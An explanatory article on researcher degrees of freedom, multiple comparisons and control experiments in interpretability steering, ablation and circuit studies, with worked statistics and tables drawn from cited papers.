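# Researcher Degrees of Freedom and Multiple Comparisons in Interpretability Intervention Experiments

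## What choices does a researcher make before reporting a successful intervention?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal workings. Much of its evidence comes from intervention experiments, in which a researcher changes something inside a model while it runs, observes how the output changes, and infers what the altered part was doing. The published report usually shows an intervention that worked, but the researcher may first have tried hundreds of others at different places in the model, at different strengths, and on different prompts. With enough attempts, the best one can look good by luck alone. Psychologists encountered the same problem about fifteen years ago, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from their field.

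### Activations, features and interventions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta used in many of these experiments, has 32 layers. At each layer, every token has a list of a few thousand numbers, called its activations. Each layer adds to the values in this list, and the model computes the next token from the values after the last layer. You can picture the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where adding a fixed pattern of numbers moves the point in a fixed direction.

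A feature is a direction in this space that researchers take to represent a concept, such as coffee or regret. They usually find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few features out of thousands. The SAE doesn't name the features, so another language model reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a short label. The preprint *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) uses Llama 3.1 8B to retest claims by the AI company Anthropic. It uses one SAE per layer, each with about 32,000 features, which gives roughly a million directions to choose from.

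A cheaper method needs no SAE. As Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) describe it in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, the researcher collects one set of prompts that express the concept, $D^+$, and another set that do not, $D^-$, then averages the activations $x$ over each set and subtracts:

$$d = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{i \in D^+} x_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{i \in D^-} x_i$$

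This gives a different vector $d$ for every layer and every token position.

Once the researcher has a direction $d$, they can steer the model by adding a multiple of $d$ to the activations $x$ at some layer: $x' = x + \alpha d$. The steering coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the change. Ablation removes a component's activation, or the part of it that lies along $d$. Patching replaces the activation with its value on another prompt. Researchers often use ablation and patching to look for circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that they claim produce a given behaviour.

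In a hypothetical steering experiment, a researcher suspects that a model has a feature for hedging. She asks when a bridge will reopen, and the unsteered model answers, "It reopens in May." She adds four times the feature's direction at layer 15, and the answer becomes, "It may reopen in May, though dates like this often slip." She reports both answers and concludes that the feature represents uncertainty. Real examples look much the same. Ronge and colleagues gave Llama the opening "My favorite drink is", and the unsteered model continued with a margarita. When they turned up a coffee feature from layer 18, using a coefficient of 2, the model continued with coffee.

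### From the first idea to the printed example

The hedging report leaves out the choices the researcher made before she got her result. She had to decide what counts as hedging, since using a word like "might", stating lower confidence and refusing to commit are different behaviours. She also had to choose a feature, and searching the labels for "uncertainty" could return dozens. A label is a weak guide to what a feature does. Ronge and colleagues found a feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" that was also active on "coffin". When they suppressed it, the model finished a sentence about a funeral with words like "casket".

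If she had built a difference-in-means vector instead, she would have had to choose the example prompts and their format. In *Shifting Perspectives*, a study of social bias in the open model Mistral 7B, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) tried two formats on eight kinds of bias and adopted the one that did better on six.

Researchers also choose which layer to steer. Ronge and colleagues got the best steering from the middle of the network, while early layers tended to give chaotic results and late ones had little influence, though they offer this only as a qualitative impression. That still leaves perhaps a dozen layers, and the option of steering several at once. *AmbiSteer* (2026), which steers image-reading models to respond to ambiguous questions by asking for clarification or listing the possible answers, compared single layers with runs of five consecutive ones. Researchers can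 also steer every token or only those after the user's question, and they can choose which token position to take the direction from. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which tests interpretability methods on models with deliberately planted behaviours, also tried an adjacent position and found no substantial gain in what it describes as an informal check.

The coefficient has the widest range of any choice. In the examples Ronge and colleagues describe, it runs from −20 to 15, and for a single feature about lists they used 15 with one prompt and 5 with another. Coefficients are also not directly comparable between papers, because Ronge and colleagues multiply the feature's own activation, whereas other teams multiply a vector of fixed length. In *AmbiSteer* the coefficient varies with the model, the dataset, the method of building the vector, the number of layers and the generation setting.

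The researcher then chooses the test prompts and the settings for generating text. The steering experiments in *The Model Organism Lottery* used 20 prompts, with six steered and six unsteered outputs of up to 512 tokens for each. They set the temperature to 1.0, so the model picked words partly at random and its outputs varied between runs. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of five steering methods on open models of at most 8 billion parameters, set the temperature to 0 and stopped at 64 tokens. An effect that emerges only after a few hundred words could appear within 512 tokens but not within 64.

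The researcher must also choose how to score the outputs. *Many Are My Names* (2026), an SAE study of the small model Gemma 3 4B, uses a second language model, which is instructed to go through all the steered outputs for a feature, find the single most coherent change, and rate how strongly each group of outputs shows it. This is a sensible way to find out what a feature does, but it uses the same outputs to form the hypothesis and to test it. Siu and colleagues first scored responses to questions about political opinion by looking for a valid answer in the model's text, but steered versions of Llama failed to give one about two-thirds of the time. They switched to comparing the probabilities of the two possible answers, and they report the switch.

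Exclusion rules can determine whether there is a result to report. Siu and colleagues discard any setting that changes the model's predictions too much on ordinary instructions. Their limit, taken from earlier work, is a KL divergence of 0.1 between the steered and unsteered next-token predictions. When they tried to suppress refusals in Gemma-2-2B by ablating a difference-in-means direction, no setting met this limit, so the experiment was left out of the main results. Without the filter, the same method reached a validation score of 0.723.

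And at some point our researcher has to stop searching and choose which outputs to print.

Suppose a researcher considers forty features with promising labels, six coefficients, two ways of choosing token positions, three sets of prompts and two metrics. Each feature belongs to one layer, so choosing a feature also chooses the layer. She then has 40 × 6 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 2,880 candidates, or combinations she could report. These numbers are illustrative, but none is unusually large. Many of the candidates would give similar results, so they are not 2,880 separate chances to succeed by luck. But the count matters even if she didn't run them all. Suppose she tried only fifty, choosing each based on the previous result. She could still have turned to the others if those fifty had failed.

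### How researchers pick the winner

Pham and colleagues report that some earlier researchers selected vectors by hand, often taking the one whose effect was "strongest or most interpretable", while others used a numerical measure.

Researchers who select an intervention by its measured results usually split their prompts into two sets. They choose the intervention using a selection set (machine-learning papers call it a validation or development set), fix that choice, and then test it once on a separate held-out set. Siddique and colleagues did this with 300 validation questions for each kind of bias. They chose layers 13 and 14, tried coefficients between −2 and 2, and found that 1.6 raised average accuracy the most, by 13.6%, but lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 3.8%. On a separate set of 600 questions per kind of bias, with each vector tuned individually, the improvement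 averaged 12.8%.

Siu and colleagues searched more widely and published the settings they selected. For each method, they tried every second layer between the 25th and 80th percentile of the model's depth. For methods with a coefficient, they also tried every whole number from −3 to 3. In Llama, that means about nine layers and seven coefficients, or about sixty settings for one such method and one behaviour. The table gives the selected layer for Llama-3.1-8B under their standard filter, with the coefficient in brackets where the method has one.

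| Method | Explicit bias | Implicit bias | Extrinsic hallucination | Intrinsic hallucination | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | 16 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| ACE | 18 | 12 | 24 | 10 | 14 |
| CAA | 8 (−3) | 16 (+1) | 16 (+2) | 12 (−3) | 14 (+3) |
| PCA | 12 (+1) | 16 (−3) | 14 (+2) | 14 (+1) | 12 (+1) |
| LAT | 8 (+1) | 8 (−1) | 8 (−1) | 10 (+1) | 8 (−1) |

DIM and ACE ablate a difference-in-means direction, while CAA adds one. PCA and LAT add a direction along which the activations, or differences between them, vary most. Explicit bias here means agreeing with toxic statements about a group, and implicit bias means relying on stereotypes when answering multiple-choice questions. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the text in the prompt, while extrinsic ones are unsupported claims.

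For implicit bias, the five methods use four different layers, from 8 to 20. CAA and PCA both use layer 16 but push in opposite directions, even though both orient their vectors towards the examples with correct answers. Siu and colleagues themselves note that there is "not much agreement among methods". This doesn't make any of the settings wrong, because the methods build different vectors and apply them differently (DIM, for example, uses the layer only to get a direction, which it then removes throughout the model). But a researcher can't look up the right layer for a concept. She has to search for it, and the answer depends on the method she happened to start with.

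A grid search also returns a best setting even when no setting works. LAT's best setting for refusal had a validation score of only 0.012, about two prompts out of 171, while DIM's scored 0.795. When Siu and colleagues removed the KL filter, LAT's best setting moved from layer 8 to layer 14, its coefficient changed from −1 to +2, and its score rose to 0.578. The choice of setting can also be nearly arbitrary when scores are high. For explicit bias in the model Qwen-2.5-7B, the settings selected for the five methods were at layers 9, 11 and 15, with scores between 0.841 and 0.875, a gap of about six prompts in 180.

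### Researcher degrees of freedom

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the choices in design, analysis and reporting that a researcher can make after seeing results. To show how much these choices can distort results, Simmons and his colleagues set out to produce evidence for a false claim, that listening to a song makes people younger. Students heard either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or a control tune. According to their birth dates, those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.040).

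A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as significant. A false positive is a finding of an effect where none exists. Everything in the Beatles report was true, but it left out a third song, ten further questions to the participants, and the team's checks of the results after roughly every ten participants. It also left out that the p-value was 0.33 without adjusting for the age of each participant's father.

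Simmons and colleagues simulated thousands of experiments with no real effect. When a researcher could choose between two outcome measures or their average, the false positive rate rose from 5% to 9.5%. When the researcher could also choose the sample size, the control variables and which conditions to report, it rose to 60.7%. These rates come from simulations of small psychology experiments and do not carry over to steering, but steering researchers make closely related choices, such as adding a second metric or omitting a set of prompts. A complete set of such analytic choices is called a specification.

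Two error rates describe a whole batch of tests. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive among all of them, and it rises quickly with the number of tests. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false positives among the results the researcher declares successful. Someone screening features for later study can tolerate a few false positives in a list of a hundred and will care about the FDR. Even when an effect is real, the best result of a search tends to look larger than it does on new data, a bias called the winner's curse.

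Searching in this way is not dishonest. Simmons and colleagues blame ambiguity and the wish for a result, not malice, and they say that everyone should explore, provided that they report exploration as exploration or follow it with an exact repeat of the design that worked. Interpretability researchers can hardly avoid searching, since nobody knows in advance which of a million features matters for hedging. But the search should be visible to readers. Ronge and colleagues say that they picked illustrative examples because they lacked the resources for a representative sample, and Siu and colleagues publish the grid, the filter and the winning settings. If a report prints only the two answers about the bridge, readers cannot tell whether the steered one came from the first candidate or from the best of 2,880.

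A researcher can limit her later choices by preregistering the experiment, which means making a dated record, before she sees the test data, of what she will measure and what will count as success. She can also run a null control, a comparison that should not show the claimed effect, such as adding a vector of the same length but random direction to the model's activations. Null controls matter more here than in "False-Positive Psychology", which tested whether listening to a Beatles song made people younger, because a large enough vector in almost any direction will change what a model writes, while a song cannot change anyone's birth date.

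## What is a false discovery when almost every intervention changes the output?

Most statistical tests start by assuming that there was no effect. In the Beatles experiment, this meant assuming that the song did nothing and that chance alone made one group younger than the other. A steering experiment can't start from that assumption. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most probable next token (greedy decoding), so it gives the same answer to the same prompt every time, apart from tiny numerical differences between machines. If it writes "It reopens in May" without the hedging vector and "It may reopen in May" with it, the vector caused the change, and no p-value is needed to show it. At higher temperatures the text varies between runs, but the probabilities behind it stay the same.

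But she would have caused some change with nearly any other vector too. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured how much in *SteerCheck*, using the open model Qwen3-14B. They built a vector to make the model less sycophantic, or less inclined to agree with a user who is wrong. Their score was the gap between the logits of the two possible answers, where a logit is the raw number a model gives a token before turning it into a probability. The vector raised this score by 4.23. They then tried 320 random directions, adjusting the strength of each so that it disturbed the model's other predictions about as much as the vector did. The random directions raised the score by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% of the vector's effect. Perhaps disturbing a model in almost any way weakens its habit of agreeing. A researcher who compared each random direction with no effect would have counted many of them as discoveries.

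A false discovery in an intervention experiment is usually a false claim about a real change in the output. A report that a feature "represents uncertainty" can contain several claims about that change, and each needs its own control.

| Claim | Control | The claim is in trouble if |
|---|---|---|
| The effect holds on other prompts | Fresh prompts that played no part in the search | the effect shrinks or disappears |
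| The method found something the network learned | The same analysis on a randomly initialised network | an untrained network gives similar results |
| This direction does more than an arbitrary push | Random directions of the same length, or with the same effect on unrelated prompts | random directions do about as well |
| The effect comes from the concept in the labelled examples | A vector built from the same examples with shuffled labels, or a vector for another concept | the other vectors do about as well |
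| This circuit produces the behaviour | Random circuits of the same size | random circuits reproduce the behaviour about as well |

### The dead salmon

The best-known warning about chance findings in a large search comes from brain imaging. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. A typical scan divides the brain into about 130,000 small cubes called voxels, and researchers test each one separately for activity related to the task. A standard analysis found "active" voxels in the salmon. Bennett and colleagues point out that with so many tests, at least one false positive is almost certain. If each test had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false positive, you would expect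 about 130 "active" voxels even if none responded to anything.

When Bennett's team corrected for the number of tests, no active clusters remained. *Go Figure*, a 2025 paper on images in neuroscience, points out that the study only argued for making this correction, though people often cite it as proof that brain scans can't be trusted. The study's one figure probably contributed to the misreading, since it shows the salmon's brain before the correction and not after.

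Interpretability researchers can reproduce the dead salmon result with an untrained network, whose weights are random. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) gave 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews to a randomly initialized BERT, an older Google language model, and averaged the activations over each sentence. At every layer, they computed the principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and tested each for a correlation with whether the review was positive or negative. Some of the correlations were significant at the 0.05 level, although a network with random weights can't have learned anything about sentiment. Méloux and colleagues deliberately didn't correct for multiple comparisons, to show what an uncorrected search finds, and they don't expect these correlations to remain significant after correction.

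Fresh prompts would also expose a finding of this kind, since a chance correlation in one set of 300 sentences should disappear in the next. They can expose weaker claims too. Luo and colleagues built new anti-sycophancy vectors from a set of fact-checking claims and tested them on 1,024 claims not used to build them. Qwen's score rose by 0.37, but its accuracy did not improve significantly. In another open model, Gemma-3-27B, the score moved by 0.13 in the wrong direction.

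### Results that survive a correction

Méloux and colleagues call the random correlations the easy case. Their harder examples use probes, which are simple classifiers that a researcher trains to read some property from a network's activations. They trained a sentiment probe on each layer of the ordinary, trained BERT, then repeated the whole procedure on 100 copies of BERT with new random weights. The random copies show how well a probe can do when the network has learned nothing. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the probe's accuracy on the trained network and $T^{(b)}_{\text{null}}$ its accuracy on the $b$-th of $B$ random copies, the p-value is

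$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)}_{\text{null}} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

The p-value is the share of networks, including the trained one, that do at least as well as the trained one. Its smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01, with 100 copies and about 0.048 with 20.

The sentiment probe beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained BERT, but at no layer did it do significantly better than on copies with random weights. A network with random weights still gives each word its own pattern of activations, and a probe can learn which patterns go with good reviews. It would therefore be a mistake to credit BERT's training for the probe's margin over random guessing. Correcting for multiple comparisons or testing on new reviews wouldn't have removed that margin, because the probe really can predict sentiment.

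When the probes predicted parts of speech, the middle layers of the trained network did beat the random copies, though by much less than they beat a simple baseline. A third test used Pythia-160m, a small open model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's input embeddings, before any layer processed them, already accounted for about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the last layers of the trained model did clearly better than the random ones. So the model had learned something about geography in those layers, but a researcher who compared the probe only with guessing would have greatly overestimated how much.

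Probes read activations without changing them, so none of these tests is an intervention experiment, but the same problem appears with other methods. Méloux and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on randomly initialised transformers produced features that looked interpretable, and in which methods for finding causal explanations succeeded on random networks. A sensible label on a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model learned the concept. Steering researchers can't easily use a fully random network as a control, because it writes gibberish with or without a steering vector, and nobody could judge whether that text hedges. Méloux and colleagues suggest milder versions, such as randomising a single block of layers, randomly rotating the activations at the layer under study, or using a checkpoint from partway through training. Several of these require no more than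 one extra run of the model.

### How hard is it to beat a random direction?

The usual control for steering is a random vector of the same length, which sometimes has very little effect. *Angular Steering* (2025) describes a method that rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector to them. When both directions defining the plane were random, five of the six models tested showed little or no steering effect.

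Beating a random direction is a fairly weak test, though, in a space with thousands of dimensions. The cosine between two directions is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The cosine between a fixed direction and a random one in $d$ dimensions has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. That is 0.014 for 5,000 dimensions, the same figure Luo and colleagues measured for their random directions. So the control compares a vector only with directions almost perpendicular to it. If a broad range of directions reduced sycophancy, a handful of random draws would miss nearly all of them.

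Equal length is also not a fair match, because a model can be far more sensitive to a push in one direction than in another. Luo and colleagues match the amount of disturbance instead. They run the model on neutral prompts that have nothing to do with the behaviour, and measure the KL divergence $\kappa$ between its steered and unsteered predictions over 16 tokens. They then adjust the coefficient of each direction until $\kappa$ is between 0.09 and 0.11. For a small push $c$ along a direction $v$,

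$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}c^2\, v^\top F v$$

where the matrix $F$, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to movement in each direction. The same push changes a behaviour score $s$ by about $c\,g^\top v$, where $g$ is the gradient of $s$, the direction in which the score rises fastest. Solving the first expression for $c$, substituting it into the second and dividing by $\sqrt{\kappa}$ gives the change in the score per unit of disturbance:

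$$\frac{\Delta s}{\sqrt{\kappa}} \approx \frac{\sqrt{2}\; g^\top v}{\sqrt{v^\top F v}}$$

Once $\kappa$ is the same for every direction, the directions differ only in how much each one changes the target behaviour for the same general disturbance. This is much closer to what people mean when they call a vector specific. However, the match depends on which neutral prompts the researcher picks.

Luo and colleagues compared their anti-sycophancy vector, which had an effect of 4.23, with 320 directions from each of three families. Directions in the first family were random in the whole space, and those in the second were random within the space spanned by the eight directions along which the activations vary most. They built the third family by shuffling labels, using the same pairs of examples as for the vector itself but tossing a coin for each pair to decide which member counted as sycophantic.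 They expected this control to be the most demanding because it changes only the labels.

| Null family | 95th percentile of effects | Draws at least as strong as the vector | Standard deviation of cosine with the vector | Draws with cosine of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random in the whole space | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Random in the main eight directions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
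| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

By the formula Méloux and colleagues use, four draws out of 320 give a p-value of 5/321, or 0.016. Luo and colleagues had set their threshold at 0.01 in advance, so the vector passed against the two random families and failed against shuffled labels. It also failed a stricter requirement about the prompts it helped least. Seven of the 128 test prompts moved by 1.5 or more in the wrong direction, which the average had hidden. A vector that made models continue English text in French passed all the requirements in two models, so they can be met, though that pass depended on fairly delicate statistical assumptions.

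The four shuffled vectors that beat the original had cosines with it of between 0.80 and 0.93, so they were nearly copies of it. The coin tosses cancel out the sycophancy direction on average, but they leave a short vector. The researcher then scales this vector up to match the disturbance of the original, and if the pairs mostly differ along one line, the scaled vector lies along that line too. Luo and colleagues show that using more pairs doesn't help, because the part along the line and the part away from it shrink at the same rate. Across 21 combinations of model, layer and example set, the standard deviation of the cosine never fell below 0.44. They still count the original vector as having failed the test, but failing to beat near-copies of itself doesn't show that a vector is useless. They recommend publishing the cosines next to the p-value.

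The same data cast some doubt on the claim that the vector is the only direction for sycophancy. Directions with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the vector still had 73% of its effect. The exact opposite of the vector lowered the score by 3.90, so direction clearly matters, but many different directions produce most of the effect. These results come from one behaviour at one layer of one model. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) reports cleaner results with four smaller models, where the steering vectors did much better than random, label-shuffled and KL-matched controls.

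Another way to make the control harder is to steer with vectors for different tasks. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave a Llama model prompts containing ten English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a word to translate. They gave a Qwen model a similar task of turning present-tense verbs into the past. They then shuffled the example answers in each prompt, so "dog" might come with the Spanish for "cat", and tried to restore the right behaviour by adding a vector built by averaging the output of selected components over 45 correct prompts. They scored the result on a scale where 0 means no improvement and 1 means as much improvement as copying in the final token's activations from the correct prompt, at the steered layer and every later one.

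They tested 64 new prompts per model and compared the task's own vector with four others of the same length. One was random and one was the vector for another task. The other two came from the difference between activations on correct and shuffled prompts, one for the prompt being tested and one averaged over other prompts. In Llama, the task's own vector scored 0.824, well above the comparisons, which scored between −0.316 and 0.085. In Qwen, the task's own vector scored 0.544 and the random vector scored 0.175, but the other three scored higher than the task's own, between 0.612 and 0.665.

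If Shih and colleagues had run only the random control, Qwen's vector would have looked specific to the past tense. Two of the stronger directions came from the same task, so it isn't surprising that they worked. It is harder to explain why the vector for a different task worked too. Shih and colleagues chose one task and one layer per model because steering worked well there, so the experiment shows that specificity can differ between models but not how often it fails.

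They also found that the Qwen vector was 77 times as long as the typical difference between activations on correct and shuffled prompts, and the Llama vector was 26 times as long. When they shrank the vectors to that typical size, the scores fell to 0.007 for Qwen and 0.017 for Llama. So even in Llama, where the direction was specific, the experiment doesn't show that steering put the model into the state it normally enters when it translates.

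### Right answers for the wrong reason

A vector can outperform every other direction and still do something different from what its name suggests. Luo and colleagues tested this with 64 science facts, writing one prompt for each in which the user states something false and another in which the user is right. A vector that reduces sycophancy should help the model correct the mistaken user without changing its answer to the correct one. They scored two models in two ways, and the vector improved the answers to mistaken users in all four cases but worsened the answers to correct users in three. The vector may simply have made the models more likely to contradict people. A researcher who tested only mistaken users, the natural test for sycophancy, would have reported four successes.

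*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) recommends a similar check for vectors that seem to repair a model's reasoning. The researcher adds the vector on related tasks where the model already gets at least 95% of answers right. If accuracy collapses, the vector was probably just pushing the model towards one answer label, which happened to be correct on the tasks the researcher had been trying to fix. The researcher studying hedging could similarly steer the model on questions like "What is two plus two?" and check that it doesn't start to hedge about arithmetic.

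### Random circuits

Researchers who study circuits need different evidence, because they claim that a particular set of components performs the task. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed formal tests of this claim and applied them to six published circuits in GPT-2 small and smaller models. In their account, an ideal circuit performs as well as the whole model when everything else is ablated or patched. When the circuit is removed, what remains of the model should carry no information about how well the original performed. The circuit should also have no unnecessary connections.

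| Circuit | Task | Matches the model | Nothing left without it | No unnecessary connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr-P | Work out what proportion of tokens are "x" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr-R | Reverse a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Predict the next variable name in Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
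| Indirect object | Finish "John gave an apple to" with the other person's name | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Give an end year later than the start year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two Tracr circuits, which come from hand-written programs compiled into a network and so have a known right answer, passed all three tests. None of the four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models did. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections in the greater-than circuit without making it a worse match for the model. In the first two columns, a pass means only that the test found no difference, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often their tests would miss a real one.

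They also compared the discovered circuits with random ones, which they built by adding random paths from input to output until they reached a chosen size. The discovered circuits did much better in this comparison. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits, which had failed all three of the stricter tests, matched the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90% of the whole model. But a random circuit is easy to beat, because leaving out one essential connection can ruin it, however large it is.

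Removing a circuit gave less consistent results. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. But when Shi's team drew the random circuits from the whole model, removing the docstring circuit no longer did clearly more damage than removing a random one. For the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, patching the entire model did less damage than patching the circuit alone, which makes little sense if damage measures importance. This anomaly disappeared when they set activations to zero instead of patching them, so at least part of the measured damage had come from the removal method.

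### When several explanations fit

Suppose a network has two separate pathways, either of which can produce some behaviour. One researcher ablates everything except the first pathway and finds that the model still produces the behaviour. Another does the same with the second. Both circuits outperform random circuits, work on fresh prompts, and have no unnecessary connections. If each researcher reports finding *the* mechanism, both are wrong, and correcting for multiple comparisons won't help because neither result was due to chance.

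Méloux and colleagues call this overdetermination, and consider it a deeper problem for the field than chance findings. In their small example, the two pathways mirror each other exactly, so even preferring the simplest explanation doesn't favour either one. A different intervention, removing the first pathway, shows that this pathway isn't the whole mechanism, because the second takes over and the behaviour continues. In a large model, the backup may work only on some prompts, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions would reveal it. Méloux and colleagues therefore want researchers to report all the explanations that fit their evidence, even when their method returns just one.

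## How large does the false-discovery risk become when thousands of interventions are tried?

A researcher can mistake one of two redundant pathways for the whole mechanism after testing a single circuit. But chance findings become more numerous as she tests more candidates, and with some simplifying assumptions, she can calculate how many to expect.

Suppose she tests a candidate that does nothing useful, and her test passes it by luck with probability α. The candidate fails with probability 1 − α. If she tests $m$ such candidates and the results are independent, they all fail with probability $(1-\alpha)^m$, so the probability that at least one passes is

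$$P(\text{at least one false positive}) = 1-(1-\alpha)^m$$

At the conventional α of 0.05, the probability of at least one false positive in independent tests of useless candidates is 5% for one test, 40% for ten and 99.4% for a hundred. Each useless candidate adds α to the expected number of false positives, so $m$ of them add $m\alpha$.

*Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026), a neuroscience paper, uses a method to detect influences between 80 neurons. Any neuron might influence any other, so there are 80 × 79 = 6,320 possible connections to test. If none of them existed, testing each at the 0.05 level would still produce about 316 false positives. Testing at five different time delays raises the number of tests to 31,600 and the expected number of false positives to 1,580. The probability of at least one false positive is practically 100% in both cases, so the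 expected number is more informative.

Searches in interpretability can be much larger. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems by Maleki, Sen and colleagues, credits SAEs with producing tens of millions of candidate features. The review also warns that many findings in the field rest on small sets of examples or qualitative judgements, and calls for statisticians to develop multiple-testing methods for circuits.

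### Ten thousand features and twenty prompts

Suppose the researcher is looking for a hedging feature. She steers the model with each of 10,000 features on the same 20 prompts, and a judge model decides whether each output hedges. Assume the judge labels 10% of outputs as hedging regardless of the feature, since models sometimes write "may" without any steering and judges make mistakes. She counts a feature as a success if the judge labels at least 8 of its 20 outputs as hedging.

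At a temperature of 0 the model itself adds no randomness. Chance comes in through the prompts, because a useless feature that scores 8 on these twenty might score 1 on another twenty. If the prompts are a random sample of those she cares about, the number of passes $X$ for a useless feature follows a binomial distribution:

$$P(X \ge 8) = \sum_{k=8}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\,0.1^k\,0.9^{20-k} \approx 0.00042$$

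Most of this probability comes from getting exactly eight passes. There are 125,970 ways to choose which 8 of the 20 outputs pass, and each has a probability of $0.1^8 \times 0.9^{12}$, for a total of 0.000356. Exactly nine passes add 0.000053, ten add 0.000006, and all higher scores together add less than 0.000001.

So a useless feature succeeds about once in 2,400 tries. This test is about 120 times stricter than the 0.05 convention, so if she had tried only one feature and it scored 8, she would have had good reason to take it seriously. But she tried 10,000, and if all of them are useless, about 4 will still succeed. If their results are also independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is $1-(1-0.00042)^{10{,}000}$, or about 98%.

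These numbers are very sensitive to the assumed 10% background rate, the share of outputs the judge passes regardless of the feature. At 15%, about 59 useless features succeed instead of 4, and at 20% about 320 do. A researcher who guesses the rate could easily be wrong by that much. The rate would probably be higher still for a judge like the one in *Many Are My Names*, which decides what change to look for after reading the outputs.

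### When the tests depend on each other

Real candidates are not independent. Two features may point in nearly the same direction, and a vector that works at layer 15 will often work at layer 16. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tried each of their steering directions at coefficients of ±0.5, ±1 and ±2, and we would expect pushes of 1 and 2 along the same direction to give related results. Using the same 20 prompts for every feature also makes the results correlated. If the model happens to hedge on those prompts anyway, every feature gets a higher score.

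If the 10,000 features were exact copies of a single useless one, they would all pass or all fail, so the probability of at least one false positive would drop from 98% to 0.04%. The expected number would still be about 4, because in the rare case where one copy passes, all 10,000 do. A more realistic case is 1,000 groups of ten near-copies. The probability of at least one false positive is then about 34%, and the expected number is still about 4, but the false positives come in groups of ten. This could mislead the researcher even more, because ten related features that all seem to cause hedging appear to confirm each other.

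In *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* (2024), Mandl, Becker-Pennrich and colleagues measured the effect of dependence in a medical dataset. They listed 48 reasonable specifications for testing whether patients' blood oxygen during brain surgery affected later complications. The specifications differed in how they handled missing values, how they estimated and averaged the oxygen readings, and which test they used. The researchers then replaced the real complications with coin tosses, so that no relationship could exist, and ran all 48 analyses on 1,000 such datasets for each of several sample sizes.

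If the analyses had been independent, at least one would have been significant in 91% of the datasets. Mandl and colleagues found at least one significant result in about 70% of the datasets with 100 patients and 76% of those with 3,000. By the first formula, 24 to 28 independent tests would give the same rates. The overlap between the analyses therefore roughly halved the effective number of tests, but the risk was still about fifteen times the nominal 5%.

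The overlap among tests might be larger or smaller for steering. Sweeping over coefficients for one feature probably adds few effective tests, while trying 10,000 features across all of a model's layers probably adds a great many.

### How many of the candidates are real?

So far we have assumed that every candidate is useless. Suppose instead that 50 of the 10,000 features really do make the model hedge, each on half of all prompts. A real feature reaches 8 passes out of 20 with probability 0.87 (the power of the test). About 43 of the 50 succeed, along with about 4 of the 9,950 useless ones, so about 9% of the successes are false. If only 5 features are real, about 4 useless ones still succeed, but they make up about half of the successes.

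| Real features among 10,000 | Real features that succeed | Useless features that succeed | Share of successes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.2 | 100% |
| 5 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 49% |
| 50 | 43.4 | 4.1 | 9% |
| 500 | 434 | 3.9 | 0.9% |

The researcher sees only the list of successes. If she has 47 and would expect 4 by chance, she can conclude that most are real, provided she has the background rate right. If she has 8, about half are likely due to chance, and she can't tell which ones from the scores. She could find out by testing those 8 again on new prompts.

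In general, if a share $\pi$ of the candidates is real and the test has power $w$, the share of successes that are false is roughly

$$\frac{\alpha(1-\pi)}{\alpha(1-\pi) + w\pi}$$

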